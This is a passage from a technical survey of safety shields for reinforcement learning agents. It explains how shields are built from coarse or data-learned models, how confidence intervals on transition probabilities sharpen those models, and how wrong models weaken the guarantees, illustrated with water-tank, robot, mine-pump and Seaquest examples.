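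*Lazy Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis* (2018) uses several grids at once, each with cells twice as wide and time steps twice as long as those of the grid below it. The algorithm uses coarse cells wherever they suffice and finer ones where the choice of action has to be precise. Doubling the time step along with the cell width keeps the model from crossing the braking threshold, because a car loses twice as much speed in a step twice as long.

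For safety rules, *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) proves that the combined controller is sound and covers at least the states the finest grid alone would cover. The multi-layer method assumes that finer layers never have looser transitions than coarser ones, which the splitting proof also requires.

### Measuring whether a shield is still useful

The simplest test is whether the starting state is winning. If it is not, the shield is useless for the task, even if it covers many other states. The size of the winning region is also easy to compute but can be misleading. In the tank with an inflow of up to 32 litres per second, 83 per cent of the states are winning, yet the shield lets the agent open the valve at only 2 per cent of the levels.

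Measuring the share of actions the shield allows would expose that problem. It is best to weight this share by how often the agent visits each state, since allowed actions don't matter in states it never visits. Even when the share is high, the shield can impose a crucial restriction. Suppose the heater is most efficient at 80 litres and the inflow limit is 10. The agent can open the valve at 68 litres and let the level rise to 80, but after closing the valve, it has to wait until the level falls below 69 before opening it again. The agent therefore cannot hold the level at 80, even though it is free to act most of the time.

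A designer can partly test in advance whether the agent can still complete its task under the shield. The test searches the model for a path to the goal that uses only allowed actions, assuming the most favorable transitions the model permits. If no such path exists, the shield makes the task impossible, because a conservative model contains every real path. If one exists, the task may still be impossible, because the path may rely on transitions that never occur in the real environment.

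Training an agent is the more direct test. In the 2024 study, the satellite agent earned a reward of 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the shield from the original coordinates and 1.50 with the shield from the new ones. Each shield allowed some actions that the other blocked, so permissiveness alone does not explain the difference in reward.

The result also depends on whether the agent trains with the shield. In the 2023 car-following task, an agent that did had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for an agent that received the shield only after training. A strict shield thus hinders the agent less if the agent can learn to work within it, so a designer should compare models with the shield active during training.

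It is harder to notice that a probabilistic shield rejects every action when it falls back on the least risky ones, as the shields in the 2026 study by Brorholt and colleagues do. If the model is so vague that no action ever passes the risk threshold, the agent keeps moving, but it takes only fallback actions. The designer should therefore count how often the fallback applies. If it applies at nearly every step, the threshold no longer limits risk.

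## How does data sharpen the starting model?

In the earlier interval example, an action could lead to a crash, a skid or safe ground. The expert's ranges gave the action a worst-case risk of 0.35, so a robust shield with a tolerance of 0.20 blocked it.

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.05 for a crash, 0.20 for a skid and 0.75 for safe ground. Since the risk after a skid is 0.5, the true risk is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The shield blocks this acceptable action only because the expert's ranges are wide, and observations can narrow them.

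Suppose the agent has taken an action N times in a given state, and k of those tries led to a given next state. The obvious estimate of that transition's probability is k/N, but a shield that treats this estimate as exact ignores sampling error. If the true probability of a crash is 0.05, ten tries have a 60 per cent chance of producing no crash, which would make the estimate zero.

### Ranges from counts alone

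A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that misses the true value with at most a stated probability τ. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. The range extends on both sides of k/N by

half-width = √( ln(2/τ) / (2N) )

Because of the square root, halving the width takes four times as many observations.

Suppose 100 tries produce 5 crashes, 20 skids and 75 safe landings, and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance that any of the three probability ranges is wrong. Each range gets a third of that 5 per cent, which gives a half-width of 0.155. The range for a crash is then 0 to 0.205, and the worst-case risk is 0.30. The shield would allow the action once the half-width fell to 0.05, which takes 958 tries.

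The guarantee requires every range in the model to be right, so *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) divides the permitted probability of error equally among all the transitions. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with the number of transitions. With a total error probability of 0.1 and ranges of half-width 0.05, a model with one transition needs 600 observations, while a model with 10,000 transitions needs 2,442 for each state-action pair. If the designer recomputes the ranges during training, the total error probability has to cover those updates too.

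Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds for rare events, which matter most to a shield. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact distribution of the counts. After 1,000 tries without a crash, and with τ at one in 100,000, the upper bound on the probability of a crash is 0.078 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.012 with Clopper–Pearson.

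### Starting from the expert's range

None of these intervals uses the range that the expert wrote down. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use a method that does, called linearly updating intervals. Besides the range, the expert states a strength n, which is the number of observations that the range is worth. The update is

new lower bound = (n × old lower bound + k) / (n + N)

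new upper bound = (n × old upper bound + k) / (n + N)

and the new strength is n + N. The method needs every lower bound to be above zero, so let the expert's range for a crash start at 0.001. With a strength of 10, the same 100 tries give:

| Next state | Expert's range | Count | New range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.001–0.2 | 5 | 0.046–0.064 |
| Skid | 0.1–0.4 | 20 | 0.191–0.218 |
| Safe ground | 0.5–0.9 | 75 | 0.727–0.764 |

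The worst-case risk falls from 0.35 to 0.17, and the shield allows the action. For a single action whose later risks are fixed, the new worst case is simply a weighted average of the expert's worst case and the risk in the data:

(n × 0.35 + N × 0.15) / (n + N)

This reaches the tolerance of 0.20 when N is three times n, which takes 30 tries at a strength of 10 and 300 at a strength of 100. An expert who is very sure of a wide range thus keeps the shield strict for longer. If the range is wide because the expert knows little, the strength should be low.

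Suilen and colleagues actually ask for two strengths, such as 5 and 10. If every observed frequency lies within its old range, the update uses the higher strength. If some frequency lies above its upper bound, all the upper bounds use the lower strength, which makes the data count for more. Likewise, if some frequency lies below its lower bound, all the lower bounds use the lower strength. Suppose the 100 tries had produced 40 crashes, 10 skids and 50 safe landings. The range for a crash would move to 0.364–0.390, which is entirely outside the expert's range but still slightly below the observed 0.40, because the old range keeps some weight.

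These ranges narrow much faster than Hoeffding's, but they come without a guarantee. Their width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the typical error of k/N shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so the range eventually becomes narrower than the error. For a fair coin, with a starting range of almost 0 to 1 and a strength of 10, a single batch of 10,000 tosses gives a range about 0.001 wide, while the observed frequency is typically off by 0.005. The range then contains the true value less than one time in ten. It misses by only a few thousandths, which may be harmless for one action but can add up over a hundred steps.

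Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that the learned model contains the real one, though they cite evidence that it works well in practice. They set the strength to 0 for their own comparison. Both bounds in the formulas above then equal k/N after the first update, so the range becomes a point estimate.

The practical evidence comes from six small tasks, which Suilen and colleagues ran 100 times each. They compared linear updating with Hoeffding ranges, with point estimates and with UCRL2, an established learning algorithm that also keeps ranges. Their printed formula for Hoeffding ranges mistakenly divides the half-width, rather than the error, among the transitions, so an implementer should not copy it.

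Linear updating was the first method to find an optimal policy in every task. In one task, the agent had to move along a chain of 30 states, and a wrong action usually sent it back to the start. Early bad luck there misled all three methods that use ranges. Linear updating and Hoeffding ranges recovered within about 100 runs, but UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. Point estimates often predicted a better result than the policy achieved, while predictions from ranges were usually cautious.

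These experiments concern policies, not shields. The agent also explored under the most favourable assumptions its ranges allowed, which is efficient but offers no protection while it gathers data.

### What prior knowledge saves

For the action that may end in a crash, the value of prior knowledge can be counted in tries and in accidents. The table assumes that the observed frequencies match the real probabilities, and it counts only crashes that follow the action directly:

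| Known beforehand | Method | Tries before the shield allows the action | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and expert's ranges | Linear updating, strength 10 | 30 | 1 or 2 |
| Graph and expert's ranges | Linear updating, strength 100 | 300 | 15 |
| Graph only | Linear updating, strength 10 | 160 | 8 |
| Graph only | Hoeffding, total error 5% | 958 | 48 |

At a strength of 10, the expert's ranges save 130 tries and six or seven crashes. They would save nothing in the last row, because once the Hoeffding ranges are narrow enough, they already lie inside the expert's. Using the Clopper–Pearson interval instead of Hoeffding's would take roughly a third as many tries.

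Knowing the transition graph reduces the data needed even further. If an action has only one possible next state, that transition has probability 1 and needs no data. Otherwise, the designer has to estimate probabilities only for the possible next states.

Without a graph, any state might follow any action, and no number of observations can prove that a transition is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the usual remedy of assuming that every real transition has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 0.01, the chance that a real transition never appears in N tries of its state-action pair is at most 0.99ᴺ, which falls to one in 100,000 after 1,146 tries. A model with 1,000 states and 4 actions would then need about 4.6 million samples just to establish which transitions exist. If the minimum is 0.001, each state-action pair needs about 11,500 tries.

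The test they state can take even more tries. It adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the next states seen so far and rules out any others once the sum exceeds 1 minus the minimum probability. With the same error, this takes about 1,215 tries if there is one next state, but about 195,000 if there are two equally likely ones, because both ranges then have to be extremely narrow. Checking separately whether each unseen state should have appeared by now avoids this.

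When the graph is unknown, the allowed error probability must also be split among more ranges. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 3 possible next states per action, a known graph has 12,000 transitions, while an unknown one has 4 million candidates. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the ranges the same width then requires about 44 per cent more samples, a small increase compared with what finding the graph requires.

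Other kinds of prior knowledge also reduce the amount of data needed. Leaving the passenger out of the taxi's model cuts the number of states to sample to a fifth. If the drone's wind is the same in every cell, every move north provides data about the same probability p, so the designer can pool the counts from the whole grid.

These calculations require observations that the agent may be unable to collect. The action in the example needs at least 30 tries, but the shield blocks it, so an agent that always obeys the shield will never try it.

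### Samples from a simulator

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the difficulty by sampling every action in every state of a simulator, where a crash does no harm. They don't need to know the simulator's probabilities, and the simulator only has to model the safety-relevant fragment. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, computed ranges with an overall confidence of 95 per cent, and built the budget shield from those ranges before the agent started to learn.

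They used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*, and compared four shields:

- **True probabilities.** This shield served as the reference.
- **Point estimates.** The shield used k/N as if it were exact.
- **Ranges on a known graph.** The designer supplied the possible transitions.
- **Ranges on an unknown graph.** The designer supplied only the minimum probability of a transition.

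With point estimates, the agent often earned a high reward but frequently broke the risk limit at small and moderate sample sizes. Both shields with ranges kept the agent within the limit wherever the researchers could build them. In a slippery version of *Pac-Man*, small samples left the ranges too wide to build a shield. The shield for an unknown graph also needed a minimum number of samples before it could rule out further transitions.

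With few samples, the reward under both robust shields was clearly lower than under the reference shield, and the agent was much safer than the limit required. The reward rose towards that of the reference shield as the number of samples increased.

The safety figures are coarse because each evaluation had only 15 episodes, though the researchers repeated each configuration with three random seeds. If 5 per cent of episodes are unsafe, a 15-episode evaluation will still show no violations 46 per cent of the time. The proof is therefore stronger evidence for the robust shields than the measurements are. The failures of the point estimates are more informative, because frequent violations show up even in a small test.

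### Samples from old records

When there is no simulator, the designer may still have records of an earlier controller. Galesloot and colleagues compute a shield from such records without further interaction with the environment. They assume that the designer knows the transition graph and which states are unsafe, and they estimate the ranges with Hoeffding's inequality.

Their shield works together with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that seek a better policy than the one that produced the records. One of these methods changes the old policy only where the records contain enough examples, and copies it everywhere else. Copying is sensible if the old policy is safe, but the method does not check this. The shield removes the old policy's unsafe actions, shares their probability equally among the permitted ones, and restricts the search for improvements to permitted actions. With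 a confidence of 90 per cent in the experiments, every action that meets the threshold in the learned model also meets it in the real environment. The threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run.

Two improvement methods ran with and without the shield, 1,000 times each, on four benchmarks. The shield helped most when datasets were small. In a *Pac-Man* maze with about 118,000 states and two ghosts, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run, whatever the size of the dataset. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded agent learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but not to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent learned to do neither. With enough data, results were similar with and without the shield.

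Galesloot and colleagues judge safety mostly from the reward, which is negative only in unsafe states. A policy with a negative average reward must therefore sometimes enter unsafe states, but a policy can also enter them and still have a positive average.

In one benchmark, a boat drifts near a waterfall, and the policy that generated the data chose actions at random 95 per cent of the time. On a real river, most of the danger would have come during data collection, before anyone computed the shield.

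### Starting with no model at all

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger and colleagues learn even the model's states from data. The agent explores an unknown environment and records what happens, and an algorithm uses these records to build a small MDP of the safety-relevant behaviour. The researchers compute a shield from that MDP and repeat the process as more records come in.

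Building a model only from records removes the modelling work, but the model then contains a danger only after a run has encountered it. The robot on the ledge would have to fall into the pit at least once before its model included the pit. A hand-drawn graph with four states and no probabilities would have included it from the first step.

### Learning while the shield is on

Brorholt and colleagues combine a known graph with data that the agent gathers while the shield is running. Their 2026 study of adaptive shielding uses the following loop:

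1. Compute ranges for all the transitions in the graph from the counts so far, which are zero at the start, and compute a shield from the ranges.
2. Let the agent act. At most steps, it takes the best action it knows among those the shield allows. With a probability of 5 per cent, it picks at random from all actions, including the ones the shield blocks.
3. After each step, add the transition to the counts and update the policy.
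4. After every 1,000 episodes, return to step 1.

The standard version uses linear updating with strengths of 5 and 10, and a robust shield with a risk tolerance of 0.05 and a lookahead of 100 steps.

At the start, the ranges are so wide that almost every action looks unsafe, so the shield nearly always uses its fallback, which allows every action whose worst-case risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. If one action has a worst-case risk of 0.999 and another a risk of 1, the agent may take either. A shield that starts with only the graph may therefore restrict the agent very little for the first 1,000 episodes. The agent's reward dropped in three of the five environments after the first update, when the shield changed most.

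An expert's ranges could help in this period because some actions would meet the tolerance from the first episode, and the fallback could distinguish better actions from worse ones. Brorholt and colleagues used the same uninformative prior throughout and left others to future research, so their results show how a graph performs without an expert's ranges.

The random choices outside the shield are deliberate, because without them the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield allowed one acceptable route. It then missed better routes in two environments. In the others, leaving out the random choices made little difference because the first route was good enough.

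This exploration leaves the agent unprotected for about five choices in an episode of 100 steps, or about 50,000 over 10,000 such episodes. If the robot on the ledge has two actions and picks one at random at 5 per cent of its steps, it tries the blocked action at 2.5 per cent of its steps, however strong the evidence that the ice is deadly. Guarantees about the actions the shield permits do not cover these random steps.

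A robust shield blocks some actions because they are dangerous and others because their ranges are still wide. If an action's risk exceeds the tolerance even in the best case, it needs no further tries, and random exploration could leave it out. Brorholt and colleagues did not test this option, since they compared only random choices among all actions with random choices among the permitted ones.

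They tested the method in five environments and repeated each configuration 100 times:

- **Aircraft.** The agent has to keep its distance from another plane that climbs and descends at random.
- **Antlion.** An ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it.
- **Sinkholes.** The agent visits goals of different value between holes.
- **Crossroads.** The agent chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, and then follows it for 100 steps.
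- **Gravity.** A spacecraft visits checkpoints that lie closer and closer to a gravity well.

In most of them, the agent broke the safety rule during training about as often as an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. An unshielded agent that received penalties for violations was generally less safe. After training, 40.1 per cent of its episodes on the crossroads and 99.2 per cent of those near the gravity well were unsafe, because the reward there outweighed the penalty.

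The next table shows how often the final policy was unsafe when the researchers updated the shield more or less often:

| Environment | States | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | 12.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Antlion | 400 | 9.7% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |

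No single update interval was best. Frequent updates made the final policy less safe in three environments and safer in one. Near the gravity well, the agent that received an update every 250 episodes was never unsafe, but its reward was negative.

Several figures exceed the 5 per cent tolerance, including those for the aircraft at every setting. The other plane's random movements take more data to learn than a fixed obstacle does, so the shield kept using its fallback, and the tolerance no longer applied.

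Robust shields were not always safer. In the aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often. The ranges along that route narrowed while those elsewhere stayed wide, so the familiar route looked safer than any alternative. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route, even if a safer one existed. An optimistic shield lets the agent try an unfamiliar route until experience suggests it is unsafe. Comparing an action's worst case with a fixed limit is sound, but when the fallback ranks actions by their worst cases, it favours the ones with the most data.

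How the shield turned counts into ranges also mattered. With point estimates, the ant hardly left its starting area. Either kind of range let it reach the goal, but only along a few narrow paths. Hoeffding ranges sometimes stayed too wide for any action to meet the tolerance. With linear updating, the shield could mostly do without its fallback after only one or two updates in every environment except the aircraft.

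The learned probabilities became much more accurate at the first update, but their average accuracy across the whole model hardly improved after that. Most of the later data came from transitions along the agent's usual routes. Brorholt and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since learning the probabilities in places the agent never visits would add risk without helping the policy.

### How far ahead the learned shield must look

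More data cannot make up for a lookahead that is too short. Brorholt and colleagues varied the lookahead between 6 and 200 steps, with the strongest effects in two environments:

| Lookahead | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
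| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

On the crossroads, when the shield's lookahead was 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road just as it did without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, the agent always took the safe road. The agent's only real choice comes at the start, so a shield that detects the danger later can't block it.

Near the gravity well, the agent can turn back at many points, so its safety rose and its reward fell gradually with each increase in lookahead. In the aircraft task, every episode ends after 20 steps, so a longer lookahead made no difference. Before any data come in, the designer can often find the necessary lookahead from the graph by counting the steps between the last real choice and the danger.

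## What does a shield guarantee when its starting model is wrong?

A coarse model is still true if it includes everything the real system can do. In the water tank's model, the level can rise by anything from 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. If the real inflow is always 1.5 litres per second, the model is coarse but true, and all its guarantees hold. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, the model is false because it excludes something the real tank can do.

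A false model can be more precise than a true one. If the designer specifies a crash probability of exactly 0.02 and the real value is 0.021, the model is false. A range from 0 to 1 would have been true but nearly useless, because it includes every possible probability.

### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transition | The graph has no edge from the ledge to the ice | The shield lets the robot walk onto the ice |
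| Range that excludes the true value | The designer puts the chance of sliding onto the ice at no more than 0.2, but it is 0.5 | The calculated risk is too low |
| Omitted variable | The taxi uses more fuel with a passenger on board, but the model has no passenger | The taxi runs out of fuel on a trip that the shield allowed |
| Wrong label from perception | The tank's sensor reads 3 litres too low | The shield looks up the wrong state |
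| Environment that changes | The brakes wear out | A model that was true at the start becomes false |

A designer can guard against some of these errors by making the model coarser. Suppose rain raises the robot's chance of sliding off the ledge onto the ice from 0.1 to 0.5. A model that leaves out the weather is still correct if it gives this chance as a range of 0.1 to 0.5. The robust shield's guarantee then also holds if rain starts halfway through a run.

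This protection can severely restrict the agent. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) gives the example of an obstacle that can move one cell per step on a grid. After three steps, it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of each grid in the paper's experiments.

### When the environment leaves the model

Alshiekh and colleagues count any opponent move that the model rules out as a win for the agent. If such moves counted as losses, the opponent could win from any state by making one. They justify this choice by arguing that the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model.

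After such a move, the game enters a "paradise state", from which the agent always wins. A program that follows the construction literally allows every action from then on.

Suppose the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second. The shield still lets the agent open the valve at levels up to 93, which allows for 6 litres of inflow over the next three seconds. But 9 litres can flow in during that time, which would raise the level from 93 to 102 in a tank that holds 100. With the correct inflow limit, the shield would have blocked opening the valve at levels above 90.

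The guarantee stops holding before the water spills. In the first second, the level rises from 93 to 96, which is impossible in the model. The agent could still prevent the spill by closing the valve early, although this would break the three-second rule. The literal shield now allows the agent to do this, but it also allows the agent to leave the valve open.

A surge of 3 litres at a level of 50 would be harmless, but it would permanently disable the literal shield. A designer can avoid this by restarting the shield from the observed level and valve history, as long as these are in the winning region. The shield then blocks actions again, but it still can't guarantee safety, because the next surge may come at a level of 93.

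If the labels are correct, a violation never comes before the environment has left the model, although both can happen in the same step. If the labels are wrong, a violation can occur while the observed run still fits the model. Suppose the inflow respects its limit of 2 litres per second, but the sensor reads 3 litres too low. The agent opens the valve at a reported level of just under 93, when the real level is almost 96. Six litres flow in and the tank overflows, but the reported level stays below 99 and so obeys the safety rule. The reported level also never rises by more than 2 litres per second, so the automaton accepts the whole run.

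### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the distance between the model's next-state distribution and the real one is at most e for every state and action, then the model's risk over h steps differs from the real risk by at most h × e.

This follows from comparing two runs of the same policy, one in the model and one in the real environment, with their random outcomes matched as closely as possible. At each step, the two runs separate with probability at most e. Until they separate, they visit the same states, so either both are safe or neither is. The probability that they separate within h steps is at most 1 − (1 − e)ʰ, which is never more than h × e.

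| Error per step, e | Steps, h | Simple bound, h × e | Sharper bound, 1 − (1 − e)ʰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |

A bound of 1 gives no information, since two risks can't differ by more than 1. The sharper bound of 0.63 is hardly more useful to a designer who wants to keep the risk below 5 per cent.

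The effect of model errors therefore grows with the length of the lookahead. Suppose e is 0.001 and the shield permits a risk of 5 per cent. With a lookahead of 15 steps, a permitted action may have a real risk of 6.5 per cent, even if the agent follows the model's most cautious policy afterwards. With the 100 steps that Brorholt and colleagues use by default, the real risk may be 15 per cent. In their crossroads example, however, the shield detected the danger in time only with a lookahead that long.

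To keep the error within one percentage point over 100 steps, the designer has to know every distribution to within 0.0001. For an action with two outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that accuracy with 95 per cent confidence only after about 184 million tries.

These bounds describe the worst case. Moving probability from one next state to another changes the risk only if one state is more dangerous than the other. In the earlier example with a crash, a skid and safe ground, moving 0.1 of probability from safe ground to the skid raises the risk by 0.05. Errors that exaggerate the danger also count towards e, but they make the shield stricter.

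Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also use the product of steps and error in their work on robust shields, where it helps bound how much discounted reward the agent can lose. Their safety theorem has no such term because it assumes that the ranges contain the real probabilities.

### One missing transition

A missing transition to an unsafe state can make the sharper bound exact. Suppose the graph omits a transition that takes the robot into the pit with probability 0.001 at every step. In the model, the risk is zero over any number of steps. The real risk over h steps is 1 − 0.999ʰ, which is 9.5 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000.

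An absolute shield can fail if its model omits a single transition, although wrong probabilities for the transitions it includes do not affect the guarantee. Testing may not reveal the omission. If the missing transition creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident at each step, a run of 1,000 steps still has a 37 per cent chance of ending without one.

### Which errors data can correct

The agent's own observations can correct a range that is too optimistic, but the correction may cost many accidents. Suppose an expert writes down a crash probability of 0.001 to 0.01 for an action that really crashes 5 per cent of the time, and the shield tolerates 3 per cent. The designer uses linear updating with a single strength n. If the observed frequency matches the real one, the upper bound after N tries is

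0.05 − 0.04 × n / (n + N)

The bound reaches 3 per cent when the number of tries, N, equals the strength, n. At a strength of 10, that takes 10 tries, and the agent will probably crash once or not at all. At a strength of 1,000, it takes 1,000 tries and about 50 crashes. The bound keeps approaching 5 per cent without reaching it, so the range remains false, although the error eventually becomes negligible.

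Old data can have the same effect as an overconfident expert. Suppose an agent has tried an action 10,000 times with a crash rate of 1 per cent, and then a worn part raises the rate to 5 per cent. The average over all the data reaches 3 per cent only after another 10,000 tries and about 500 more crashes. Brorholt and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the environment does not change.

Data can even make a correct model wrong. Suppose that the robot on the ledge faces rain on one day in four, and that reaching the ice leads to the pit with probability 0.2. The expert's range of 0.1 to 0.5 for sliding onto the ice gives a worst-case risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent, so a shield with a 5 per cent threshold blocks the action. If the designer pools the data from all days, the range narrows around the average of 0.2 and no longer includes the rainy-day probability of 0.5. The calculated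 risk falls to about 4 per cent, and the shield allows the action even in the rain, when the risk is still 10 per cent.

A deleted transition may survive any amount of data. Brorholt and colleagues estimate probabilities only for the transitions in the designer's graph. One of their methods computes a point estimate for each listed next state s′:

(w + count of s′ − 1) / (sum of the same expression over all listed next states)

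Here w is the weight of the prior. If the designer leaves out the ice, going forward on the ledge has only one listed outcome, staying there. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so the estimate is 1, even if the robot has already slid onto the ice a hundred times.

Errors that make the shield too cautious persist because the shield prevents the agent from collecting evidence against them. Suppose the expert gives a crash probability of 0.3 to 0.5 when the real value is 0.01. With a strength of 10 and a tolerance of 5 per cent, 113 tries would be enough for the shield to allow the action, but an agent that always follows the shield will never try it. With the random exploration described earlier, which tries a blocked action on 2.5 per cent of visits, the agent would need about 4,500 visits to that state.

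Data from an agent that obeys its shield therefore correct optimistic errors, often through accidents, but leave many pessimistic ones in place. This problem arises in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), where the shield's model comes entirely from the agent's records. The algorithm merges situations that have looked alike so far, so one accident can lead the shield to block similar actions elsewhere. If it wrongly merges a safe situation with a dangerous one, the shield blocks harmless actions and the agent may never discover the mistake.

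They reduce this risk by merging two situations only if the records contain a long enough sequence of events that followed both, and by having the shield treat unobserved outcomes as safe. They acknowledge that the shield may still keep the agent from ever collecting all the data the algorithm needs to learn the correct model. They argue that the shield will nevertheless eventually block every unsafe action, as long as the agent keeps trying all the permitted actions and its episodes are long enough. This argument does not guarantee that the shield will eventually allow every safe action.

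Waga and colleagues' results suggest that this can hurt the final policy. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, the best policies trained with the shield were safe in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for policies trained without one. They think the shield probably blocked useful exploration as well as dangerous exploration.

### Experiments with false models

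In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) trained agents in environments that matched the shield's model, then tested them in environments that broke one of its assumptions. In one task, the agent controls a mine pump that must run after high water and stay off after methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The model assumes that high water and methane never occur together, but in the test environment they sometimes do.

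Whenever both occurred, the two rules contradicted each other, and the fixed shield let the agent's choice through. A sensible response existed, which was to keep the pump off until the methane cleared. Georgescu and colleagues counted a run as successful if it followed a corrected rule that requires pumping only when there is no methane:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the test | Reward in the test |
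|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent with a shield that repairs its model | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller based on the original model | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller based on the corrected model | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield still replaced 40 per cent of the agent's actions in the test, so frequent intervention did not show that it was working. Two learning methods that limit violations without a shield also fell from complete success in training to about 1 per cent success in the test.

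The other task was the submarine game *Seaquest*. In the model, the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. In the test, it used two units per step once the supply had fallen to a certain level. The fixed shields had prevented the submarine from running out of oxygen during training, but they failed in the test because their winning regions came from the wrong oxygen model.

Suppose the submarine is 20 steps from the surface with 20 units of oxygen, and consumption doubles once 15 units remain. The model allows this position because it predicts that the oxygen will last just long enough. The supply actually runs out at the thirteenth step, seven steps from the surface. A maximally permissive shield lets the agent go up to the limits of the model, where even a small error can be fatal. In this game, the two methods without a shield never ran out of oxygen because they had learned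 very cautious policies, but they earned much less reward.

These experiments show that complete failure can follow a perfect training record. The researchers chose which assumption to break, so the results do not measure how often real models fail this way.

Jin and colleagues report that their shield is robust to distribution shifts, such as the gap between a simulation and reality. In their experiments, however, the agent's map was out of date, while the shield's safety model was correct. The agent learned a route through a small grid, and the researchers then put obstacles on it. Without a shield, the agent hit an obstacle. A basic shield stopped the agent in time but left it stuck.

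Their own shield simulates the next few steps with the safety restrictions in place and temporarily updates the agent's estimates of which actions are best. When the shield looked one step ahead, the agent found a new route to the goal without retraining. The experiments, all in simulated grid worlds, support the claim that a correct shield can protect an agent with a false model, but they do not test a shield whose own model is false.

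### Whether an imperfect shield is better than none

The best evidence for using an imperfect shield comes from Waga and colleagues. Their shield started with no model and learned an incomplete one, yet it reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven benchmarks. The reduction was about 77 per cent in a car-racing game but much smaller in the grid world with two robots, from 6,996 episodes without a shield to 5,623 with it. An older shielding method, tested for comparison, did slightly worse in the grid world than no shield, with 7,322 episodes. It was so pessimistic that it often found no safe action, and the agent then explored as if it had no shield.

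The argument against relying on such a shield is that its record may overstate its protection. The fixed shield in the mine had a perfect training record because the training environment never tested the false assumption. An agent may also learn less caution when a shield protects it, as Carr and colleagues found when they suddenly switched the shield off. In the situations it gets wrong, a false model can have the same effect as switching the shield off.

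Part of the false assurance comes from quoting the shield's risk limit without the designer's doubt about the model. Suppose a shield limits the risk of a violation to 1 per cent, and the designer is 95 per cent sure that the model contains the truth. If nothing is known about what happens when the model is false, the overall risk may be as high as

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 6 per cent

Tightening the shield's limit to 0.1 per cent lowers this figure only to about 5.1 per cent. Raising the designer's confidence to 99 per cent lowers it to about 2 per cent, so checking the model helps more here. According to Heck and colleagues, shields whose models adapt to data can also provide provable safety only if there are formal guarantees on the model's accuracy.

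Whether an imperfect shield is worth having depends on what would happen without it. If the agent would train in the same place anyway, preventing a fifth of the violations, as in the grid world, is a clear gain. If people allow the agent near them only because it has a shield, the remaining four fifths are a reason to keep the agent away.

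## How can a wrong model be detected and repaired while the agent runs?

A program that runs alongside the shield can check whether the model allows each observed combination of previous state, action and new state. In the water tank model, an open valve raises the level by at most 2 litres per second, so if the reading jumps from 93 to 96 litres in one second, either the model or the sensor is wrong.

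A single observation can reveal a transition that the model rules out, but only if the readings are precise enough. The tank's automaton receives only one-litre bands, and it accepts a move from band 50 to band 52. The level could have risen from 50.0 to 52.9 litres in that move, which is 0.9 litres more than the limit allows.

A single step can't show that a probability in the model is wrong. If the designer assumes the robot has at most a 0.2 chance of sliding off the ledge onto the ice, one slide is consistent with the model. Even ten slides in a row are possible, although the chance is at most about one in ten million.

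Sometimes the first visible deviation is the accident itself. If the graph lacks an edge that leads straight into the pit, the check can detect the mistake only after the robot has fallen in. A warning before the accident may also come too late. In the earlier submarine example, oxygen consumption doubled once 15 units remained. The check detects the deviation at the first abnormal step, which leaves the submarine with 13 units. The oxygen runs out seven steps later, but the submarine needs 14 steps to reach the surface.

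### A simple test for a range

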